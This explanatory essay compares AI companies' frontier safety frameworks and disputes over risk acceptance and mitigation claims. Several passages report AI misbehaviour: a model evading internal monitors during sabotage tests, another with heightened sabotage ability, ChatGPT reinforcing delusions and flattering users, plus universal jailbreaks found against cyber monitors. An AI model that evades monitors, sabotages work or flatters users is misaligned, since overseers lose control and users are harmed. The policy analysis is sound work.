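Open release also has a safety benefit. Meta points out that outsiders can inspect the model and assess its abilities independently, so more people may find problems. But the company can't recall released copies if someone finds a serious problem. Meta would publish an updated report when it moves a model from closed to open release. This is sensible because the same model can carry a different residual risk without the company's controls.

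### Early access for defenders

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic expected other companies to develop similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers could use such models against it. In May, Anthropic judged that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public.

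A flaw that defenders know about is still dangerous until someone writes a fix, called a patch, and users install it. The roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and then had to get them fixed.

Partners that own their software should do well on the four tests because they joined the project, learn of the flaws directly, and can change their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing the model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can't see what partners quietly repair in their own products, so nobody outside the project can work out the total benefit.

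Open-source software is a harder case, because its maintainers are often volunteers who did not ask for the reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its scans have found in open-source software. The table shows the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number | Share of reports | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 100% | Anthropic has sent the information |
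| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% | The maintainer has replied |
| Patched | 629 | 12% | A fix exists |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that an acknowledgement means only that a maintainer has responded, so it is weak evidence that anyone has agreed to fix the flaw. Even the last row somewhat overstates the protection because, as Anthropic cautions, many users may not have installed the patches.

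Maintainers' ability to handle the reports seems to be the main obstacle. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without the usual check by an outside security firm. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, but in general maintainers must then separate real flaws from false alarms themselves. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by a security company, notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. The outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix.

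GitHub and Microsoft took on more of the checking in their own pilot, reducing thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Sending fewer reports may protect users better if it lets maintainers deal with them.

Critics and Anthropic disagree about how much maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck counted 217 fixes against 37,966 findings, or 0.6%, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated the number of fixes. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches for 5,087 reports, or 12%. VulnCheck took its number of fixes from the public ledger, where Anthropic withholds details until a disclosure period ends. Its 37,966 findings include every candidate flaw, most of which Anthropic had not yet reported. Maintainers can't respond to reports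 they haven't received, so 12% is the better measure of whether they act on the ones they get.

The November figure is still low. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, or 14%, and Anthropic expected many more patches because most reports were recent. The two figures are not strictly comparable because November's covers flaws of all severities, but nothing suggests that maintainers are catching up. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since a description of an unpatched flaw can help attackers. The ledger partly addresses the complaint because it includes a digital fingerprint of each reported finding, which outsiders can later compare with the full details.

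Glasswing has probably reduced the risk to people who use the patched software. Most of the reported open-source flaws remain, and they will become more dangerous as attackers get models that can find them.

### Advice to governments as a safeguard

Under the guidelines in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reached the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and would contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness. For a model at the High threshold in cybersecurity, it would contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence, alongside security controls and safeguards against misuse.

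Anthropic has a similar plan for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons. It would extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying attack methods, and advise policymakers on early detection and response. The Frontier Model Forum calls such help "supporting ecosystem" mitigations.

This advice could be valuable because a company's filters cover only its own models, while early detection of an outbreak helps whether the pathogen came from nature or from an attacker using any company's model. OpenAI says few societal safeguards are available against the Critical biological risk, and only governments can supply many such safeguards.

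A policymaker who has been well briefed on the risk may have no budget or authority to act on it. A government as a whole is more able to act, but building up disease surveillance or vaccine production can take years. OpenAI and Anthropic could both do everything they have promised here without any government accepting the task, because a paper would count as a contribution even if every ministry ignored it.

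OpenAI's halt would limit the risk from its own model even if governments did nothing, so the advice supplements the halt. Anthropic's plan depends more on others. The company says it expects to keep meeting its own recommendation to the industry for known weapons, but its plan for new weapons includes no such statement.

If Anthropic's protections fell short of its recommendation, better public detection and response could make up part of the difference. For example, an agency might start testing waste water in major cities and find outbreaks two weeks sooner. This would make outbreaks less severe, and experts could try to estimate by how much. Anthropic could reasonably claim some credit if its advice had led to the programme. If no agency acted, the public would bear the remaining risk without having agreed to it.

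## When the remaining risk counts as acceptable

After a company has added its safeguards and passed on what risk it can to others, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. The rule for that decision is called an acceptance criterion. It usually depends on a baseline, which is the situation the company compares the risk against.

In the earlier example of 40 would-be biological attackers, a filter and a ban after five tries cut the yearly chance of an added attack from 27% to 7%, but few people would accept a 7% chance every year. The company could still say its release adds little to the danger if a rival's unfiltered model already offered attackers the same help.

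### Four acceptance criteria

| Company | Criterion | Baseline | Who decides | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Tools available in 2021 for some thresholds, other companies' models when judging safeguards | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names | None for acceptable risk |
| Google | Residual risk is at "an acceptable level", judged holistically and in proportion | A world without generative AI for misuse thresholds, other public models for releases | The "appropriate governance function" | None for acceptable risk |
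| Meta | Risk is down to that of a "moderate or lower" model | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Example pass marks for some tests |
| Anthropic | Benefits justify the risk. The recommendation to the industry is a "strong argument" for safety | The best AI models of 2023 for new weapons, rival models in some decisions | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | None for acceptable risk |

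The figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework define which harms the framework covers, but they don't set a limit on acceptable risk. A one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths are both risks of a covered harm, and the figures do not show which of them OpenAI would accept.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers how capable the model is, what harm could follow, how well the safeguards work and how much risk other companies' models already create. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, and the board can reverse the decision.

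OpenAI has since added two useful practices. It has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they had. It also records why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. An auditor could check a condition such as "a universal jailbreak stays in circulation for more than a week", but the framework contains no example.

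In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, and promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On 18 August 2026, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Two weeks later, in September, OpenAI applied its criterion to a Critical-level model for the first time and concluded, under that same framework, that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk.

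The evidence included a set of jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But OpenAI did not publish a pass mark, so readers cannot tell whether it would have held Astra back if the model had refused only 80%.

The decision also involved a trade between safeguards, as one became stronger and another weaker. OpenAI reported that Astra respected security restrictions better than Sol did, but was also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI judged the combination acceptable, although its framework has no rule for how much improvement in one safeguard makes up for a loss in another.

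The criterion did have some force. OpenAI's training pause that August lasted two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run.

Google automatically accepts the risk from a model that reaches none of Google's capability levels, reasoning that such a model should not be able to contribute substantially to serious harm. If a model is above a capability level for misuse, Google weighs how widely it will release the model along with the factors already described, such as rival models and past attempts at misuse.

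Google also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want to steal the weights of a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks. It still recommends less than its strongest security for such a model, because defenders could adapt and stronger security would slow innovation.

This approach is reasonable, since every safeguard has drawbacks. But judging whether a safeguard is proportionate requires estimates of both the risk and the drawbacks, and Google's framework gives neither. OpenAI provides a rare figure for one drawback, reporting that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

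### Meta's three risk levels

Meta assigns each model a risk level before counting safeguards. A model is "high" if releasing it could substantially contribute to a scenario that leads to catastrophe, meaning that it could be a material factor in the outcome. It is "critical" if continued development alone could do so, or if release could uniquely enable such a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned setting. A "moderate or lower" model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to any such scenario.

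Meta can release models rated high or critical risk once tested safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. This standard is clearer than "acceptable" because it specifies the level the risk must reach. The definition of critical is slightly odd, since it includes risks that Meta cannot mitigate, yet Meta must mitigate them before release. The definition and the release requirement are consistent if Meta changes how it deploys the model, for example by giving it to a few vetted partners instead of the public.

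Meta is the only company in the table that gives pass marks for safeguards, and these marks are illustrative. On BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help with biological weapons, Meta requires the model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. Against a typical collection of attacks, the requirement falls to 40%, which allows unsafe answers to as many as 60% of the requests.

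If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of getting an unsafe answer, at least one of three attempts would succeed 94% of the time. Someone who needed ten separate answers and made three attempts at each would get all ten about 52% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that such a model "could not" substantially contribute to an attack. The 40% minimum is low, although Meta also requires strong evidence that safeguards withstand attack and may raise the pass marks for more dangerous models.

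The examples for loss of control are also lenient. Once a model passes certain capability tests, Meta requires a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. If the second score is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves, a model could misbehave in half of them and still pass.

Meta uses another number to help decide whether a model's risk is moderate before counting any safeguards. For two of its three cyber outcomes, it treats a model as moderate or lower if the model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each exercise. If the exercises were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model at that limit would succeed on about 13% of single attempts.

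These numbers have an advantage that the other companies' phrases lack. An outsider can dispute 40%, and can check whether a model reached it.

In April 2026, Meta revised the first version of its framework, from February 2025, replacing "Stop" for critical models and "Do not release" for high ones with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". It also widened the main test for the upper levels from uniquely enabling a catastrophe to substantially contributing to one. More models should therefore reach those levels, but it is clearer that Meta can continue to develop or deploy them with mitigations.

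### Benefits as a reason to accept a risk

Anthropic will explain in its periodic public Risk Reports whether it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits". The "strong argument" standard is only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on the company's own decisions.

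Weighing benefits is sensible in principle, and doctors and regulators do it when they approve drugs with serious side effects. But it also means that a risk can become acceptable without becoming smaller. Suppose a model causes an average of 10 deaths a year through misuse and saves 500 lives a year through medical research. If a new use saves another 500, the company could let deaths from misuse rise to 20 and keep the same ratio of lives saved to deaths. The net number of lives saved would rise from 490 to 980 a year, though the company had added no safeguard.

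The people who benefit may also differ from those who are harmed. A patient who takes an approved drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, while the victim of an attack may never have used the model.

Some of the benefits are hard for outsiders to value. When Anthropic takes rival models into account, it includes among the benefits considerations related to its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. A company that believes its presence at the frontier makes the world safer will judge many releases acceptable by this test.

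Meta also considers benefits and concedes that judging them is partly subjective. Google can accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks.

### Baselines from 2021 to the present market

The same model can look very dangerous or barely dangerous depending on the baseline. Suppose a novice with the new model has a 1% chance of making a known pathogen. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

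| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 0.1% | Ten times |
| Today's world without generative AI | 0.2% | Five times |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 0.25% | Four times |
| Rival models now on the market | 0.9% | About 1.1 times |

OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for its High biological threshold and assumes unlimited access to that year's tools. For AI research, its baseline is its own researchers in 2024. Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI. Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023 when assessing whether a model can replace a scarce specialist in developing new chemical or biological weapons.

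Meta uses more than one baseline. Its framework covers only outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools and no general-purpose AI. But its uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people with a task, compare people using the model with a control group that may use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. On the invented numbers, Meta could include an outcome in its framework because AI makes it five times as likely, and then run a study in which people using the new model hardly do better than the control group.

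A fixed baseline still counts past increases in risk. But it is hard to test, because few volunteers in 2026 work as people did in 2021, and testers cannot easily withhold information that AI models have since helped to spread. A baseline of rival models is much easier to test and better shows what one more release would change.

Judging each model against the market baseline can hide a large total increase in risk, because the baseline rises with each release that adds risk. Suppose the chance starts at 0.1%, and ten companies in turn each release a model that raises it by 0.1 percentage points. The chance rises to 1.1%, eleven times where it started, although no company added more than 0.1 points. The last release would look especially harmless because it raised the chance by only a tenth, from 1% to 1.1%.

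OpenAI and Google use a fixed or AI-free baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and may use the market baseline to decide whether those safeguards are good enough. A company can therefore announce that a model lets novices do much more than they could in 2021, and still release it because it adds little to what they can do today.

### The marginal-risk argument

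With rival models as the baseline, a company can argue for a release on the ground that its marginal risk is small. The argument has four premises:

1. Another developer offers a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards.
2. People whom the careful company turns away will use that model instead.
3. The careful company's stricter safeguards therefore prevent little harm.
4. Those safeguards, or a delay, have a real cost.

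The conclusion is that the careful company may relax its safeguards or go ahead with a release it would otherwise have held back.

OpenAI has the strictest test for the first premise. Before it lowers its requirements, it must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. Google gives the example of a public model at the same capability level with less effective mitigations. Anthropic compares current and future models with those of competitors, so a forecast may count. These comparisons are difficult because companies keep many details of their safeguards secret.

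None of the three frameworks gives evidence for the second premise. Switching to another chatbot may take a minute, but an attacker may not know which one will help, may lack access to it or may be refused again. The premise also fits misuse much better than misalignment. Google lists rival models among the factors for misuse, but not for a release of its own models that can accelerate AI research. It does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a rival's poorly safeguarded model does not make Google's own model less likely to sabotage Google's systems.

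The third premise can stop being true after the decision. If the rival improves its filter a month later, the company that relaxed its own safeguards may then have the weakest ones.

The companies describe the downside in the fourth premise differently. Google refers to innovation, while Anthropic fears that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research and the least careful would set the pace of development.

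The companies also attach very different conditions to the argument.

| Company | Public disclosure | Limit on weakening safeguards | Extra approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It must acknowledge the adjustment | No meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's | None stated |
| Google | None specific to the argument | None specific to the argument | None stated |
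| Anthropic | It must publish how rivals compare, how this affected its decision, the benefits, and what it did to encourage regulation | None tied to rivals in general | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help to choose its board.

OpenAI's conditions are the firmest, but they may not cover every use of the argument. OpenAI's advisory group already considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it makes its ordinary judgment about whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. OpenAI may intend the conditions to apply whenever a rival's weak safeguards affect its decision, but it doesn't say so.

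The promise to stay more protective than the other developer still allows companies to weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly better than the weakest company's. Suppose five companies block 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 80% of harmful requests, and all adopt OpenAI's clause. The fifth could not use it, because no rival is less protective. The other four could each drop to 81% and still be more protective than the fifth. The average share of harmful requests that get through would then rise from 6% to about 19%.

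OpenAI's other limit, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, might block this. But it would not if attackers were already using the fifth company's model, as the argument assumes.

Google's security rules have a similar weakness. Google may consider a model's weights adequately protected if their protection matches what others give similar models. If every company did the same, all of them could meet the standard without any being secure.

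### Five similar models

Suppose 100 people a year attempt a biological attack, and access to any one of five similar models raises each person's chance of success by one percentage point. Together the models add 100 × 0.01 = 1 expected successful attack a year. Suppose also that each time a company withdraws its model, two attackers give up and the rest switch to another model, if any remain.

| Models on the market | Attackers with help | Added attacks a year |
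|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 94 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 92 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each company can truthfully report that its model adds only 0.02 attacks a year, given the other four models. These five figures sum to 0.10, but the models together add 1.00 attacks a year. The reports therefore omit nine-tenths of the added risk, and each company could call its own contribution acceptable.

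The first release adds 0.92 attacks a year, which is most of the total increase. At that point the first company has no rival's model to compare its own with, but the next four companies do. Once those four have released their models, the first company can make the same comparison and also report a marginal risk of 0.02.

An equal division would give each company 0.20 attacks a year, ten times the figure in its own report, and both figures are correct. A company that wants to know how much the risk would fall if it alone withdrew should use 0.02, while a government that can order all five to withdraw should use 1.00, because the order would remove that much risk.

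The example also shows that Meta's criterion is ambiguous. If an attacker uses one of the five models and any of the other four would have worked equally well, it is unclear whether that model was a "material factor" in the attack. The model was a material factor if Meta considers what the attacker did, but perhaps not if Meta considers what would have happened without it.

A company acting alone has a serious argument against withdrawing its model. Withdrawal would prevent one attack every 50 years on average, leaving the public almost as exposed as before, and customers would lose everything else the model does for them. Some people might even be worse off if those customers moved to a company with weaker safeguards.

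The reply depends heavily on how many attackers switch. Each company starts with 20 of the 100 attackers. If 10 of those 20, rather than 2, gave up when their model was withdrawn, the withdrawal would prevent 0.10 attacks a year, five times as many. The companies' frameworks contain no estimate of how many would switch.

It also assumes that rivals ignore what the company does. Anthropic hopes to spread its recommendations partly through "example-setting", which would work only if rivals respond to one another. If one company's stricter filter led the other four to adopt equally strict ones, it would deserve credit for far more than 0.02, and it would deserve blame on the same scale if relaxing its filter led them to relax theirs.

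### Anthropic's change of promise

Anthropic has moved from a promise about its own models' risk to a policy that takes rivals into account. Its October 2024 policy kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now describes its policy before February 2026 as a commitment to reduce its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Absolute risk is the models' residual risk, with nothing subtracted for the risk that rivals contribute.

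Version 2.2, from May 2025, is an example of the older approach. Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. It argued that the few employees capable of such a theft did not significantly affect the level of risk. Critics could dispute that judgment, but it was about the size of the risk and did not depend on how well rivals guarded their models.

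Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

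The company also stopped listing the exact controls that future models would need, because it had found such lists too rigid.

Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for known weapons and for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, but for models that can automate AI research, it broadly expects only "to lead the industry" in reducing risk. A developer could meet that relative standard while its remaining risk was still high, as long as its competitors' risk was higher.

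Three further commitments depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate AI research, and that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay as needed to match or exceed their overall protection.
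- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay.

The first two commitments do not cover the case where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases outside these commitments, but it has not promised to. In the five-model example, one careless company out of five would be enough to make the commitments not apply.

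The main objection to the change is that the new policy gives Anthropic the most freedom when other developers are careless, which is when a promise about absolute risk protects the public most. The company also has to judge its rivals' safety while competing with them for customers, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to make that judgment. Anthropic's prediction could also be partly self-fulfilling, because each developer that reserves the right to relax gives the others a reason to expect that it will.

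Anthropic's claim about what a developer loses by pausing is plausible for a long pause but weaker for a short one. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August 2026 and still released Astra at the start of September. A developer that stopped for two years might well lose the staff, money and models it needs for safety research, and OpenAI's short pause is little evidence of whether it would.

If Anthropic would have abandoned the old commitment under pressure from competitors, the public is also better off knowing that in advance. The new policy requires Anthropic to acknowledge when it considers its models a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. In the five-model example, a company that followed this rule could not report only its 0.02.

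Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. An overseer with authority over all five companies could set a limit for the total of 1.00, and a company could no longer meet that limit by citing the other four.

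## Public announcements that a risk has been mitigated

No such overseer exists yet, so the public usually has to rely on what a company announces about its own risks. Four announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic between May 2025 and August 2026 differ widely in what they claim and in the evidence behind them.

### Altman on mental health, October 2025

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". According to Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, ChatGPT would get more personality, and verified adults could use it for erotica from around December.

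Earlier that year OpenAI had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and a family was suing the company over their teenage son's suicide. OpenAI then introduced a safer model, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend, according to the New York Times account in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

Altman's sentence most naturally means that the risk of harm had fallen enough for OpenAI to remove some of its safeguards. But in the same post he said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. The restrictions were therefore part of the mitigation, and a good record with them in place would not show that ChatGPT was safe without them.

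Altman also mentioned "new tools". In *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025), OpenAI said it was building a system to predict users' ages, which would treat people as under 18 when it was unsure. The system could keep erotica from children, but it would not help an adult in a crisis.

Altman published no evidence with the post. GMX reported that Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, asked why the public should believe that OpenAI had fixed the problems. In a New York Times essay, also published by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he wrote that OpenAI should "prove it" and publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. He pointed out that OpenAI had admitted releasing the withdrawn version without testing for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although the test costs less than $10 in computing power.

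OpenAI published figures on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The company had updated the default model at the start of the month with advice from more than 170 clinicians. The numbers of people in the table are calculated from 800 million weekly users, the figure Altman had given that month.

| | Possible psychosis or mania | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
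|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Approximate number of people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% fewer | 52% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Answers that met OpenAI's standard in an automated test, before and after the update | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The first two rows count people whose conversations showed signs of distress. They do not show whether ChatGPT caused the distress or made it worse, and many of these people would have been unwell anyway. Adler objected that OpenAI had left out historical comparisons, so nobody could tell whether things had improved. His criticism is fair for the first two rows but not for the last two, which compare the new model with older ones.

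The last two rows are reasonable evidence that the model's answers got better, though the size of the improvement depends on the test. In the automated test on psychosis and mania, the share of answers that fell short dropped from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 89%. Clinicians found a reduction of only 39%. The two tests used different conversations and different older models, so both results can be right. Clinicians agreed with one another on what counted as a good answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

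None of the figures measures harm. A model can give the recommended answer to a suicidal user, and the user may still come to harm. To find out whether the risk had fallen, OpenAI would have needed data on what happened to users afterward, such as suicides or hospital admissions, which are much harder to collect. The figures also describe ChatGPT before OpenAI relaxed its restrictions as Altman had announced, so they could not show that relaxing them was safe. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, which suggests that it did not yet know.

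Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, claiming that the company aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, as Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October 2026, exactly a year after Altman's post. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and either assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has strong protections for younger users.

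These are allegations, and some of the events behind them may date from before October 2025. A court could rule for the states without deciding whether the risk had fallen by the time Altman said it had.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, May 2025

Anthropic had made a much more specific claim five months before Altman's post. On 22 May 2025, it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the third level of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It described the measures for the released product as "designed to limit the risk of Claude being misused" to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other measures would make the model's weights harder to steal.

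This also implies a lower probability of harm, but it specifies the harm and the two ways it could occur. The word "limit" indicates that some risk remains, whereas someone reading Altman's post could easily conclude that the problem was over.

Anthropic also named its safeguards against misuse, which were its Constitutional Classifiers, monitoring for jailbreaks, and rewards for people who reported jailbreaks. It listed more than 100 security controls against theft, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

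Anthropic also said it had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to need these protections. It could not rule this out, and called the step "precautionary and provisional".

Anthropic's evidence was better than Altman's but incomplete. It released a longer report with the announcement, and a few months earlier it had published tests of its classifiers, including the public test in which one participant found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not estimate how likely an attacker was to succeed. Outsiders could try to get past the classifiers but could not verify the security controls. Anthropic had also narrowed its security standard that same month to exclude sophisticated insiders, so its claim about theft did not cover them.

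Nine months after the announcement, Anthropic dropped its policy's commitment to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, later described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. The ASL-3 announcement partly supports his view, since Anthropic took on the burden of the safeguards without being sure that its policy required them.

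Gallagher also points out that Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with California's SB 53. She says it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them. If so, an announcement like the one in May 2025 can describe mitigations well beyond any the state could enforce.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states in its introduction that this meant "activating the associated safeguards". Fortune (2026) reported that on release day OpenAI also listed its "mitigations", which included safety training, automated monitoring and trusted access for advanced abilities.

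The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting a safeguard that its own framework required for models used widely inside the company. The safeguard was meant to protect against a misaligned model, which might deceive its developers or sabotage their work. The group argued that OpenAI might have broken California's SB 53, which makes a developer's framework binding and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

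The dispute turns on one row of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has three parts.

| Part of the row | What it contains for High capability in cybersecurity | Long-range autonomy mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or can automate the discovery and use of important security flaws | No |
| Risk | More and larger cyberattacks | No |
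| Risk, continued | A model that could get around OpenAI's controls might undermine its ability to manage every other risk | Yes, "in conjunction with" it |
| Required safeguards | Security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and help for cyberdefence | No |

Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without a person directing it.

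The Midas Project reads the table to mean that a model that reaches the threshold needs everything in the last row. The list of safeguards makes no exception for models without long-range autonomy. It does include other conditions, such as "for large-scale internal deployment", so OpenAI evidently added conditions where it wanted them.

OpenAI treats each safeguard as addressing a particular risk. In its view, safeguards against misalignment address a risk that arises only if the model also has long-range autonomy, so a model without that ability does not need them.

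Another table in the framework gives some support to OpenAI's reading. Its entry on long-range autonomy proposes a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is rated High or Critical in any category. The entry fits OpenAI's reading if it applies only to models with long-range autonomy. If it applies to all models, OpenAI would have needed such a report for every model it had already rated High in biology.

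The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text, but OpenAI's better explains why the safeguard exists. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High model needed these safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release.

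Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its own experts. The evidence was mixed. The model failed every challenge in an outside test of long, multi-stage attacks, but it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks in OpenAI's own test, up from 8 for its predecessor. US government testers also found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours.

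OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it treated the lack of evidence of long-range autonomy as grounds for leaving out the safeguard. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, it would have needed the safeguard on either reading.

OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and wrote in the system card that this did not prevent harm well enough to meet the framework's requirements for internal use. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that the model rarely deceived people but was better at sabotage than any model the group had tested before. Apollo warned that such gains might weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do. OpenAI had made this kind of argument about autonomy.

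The published evidence on misuse by customers was much fuller. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They found six, or about one every 229 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded with about 78% of a set of forbidden requests.

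OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks its testers had found and to fix them later. It considered the remaining risk from unknown jailbreaks "sufficiently minimized" because they would be hard to find, monitoring could still catch the people who used them, and it could respond quickly once they became public. The British result weakens the claim that they would be hard to find. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 89% of the dangerous answers, but three of every four answers it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI listed these false alarms as a remaining risk because they can delay the detection of real attackers.

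OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model's release. The allegation is unproven, but OpenAI's own document shows both the omission and the lack of a robust test.

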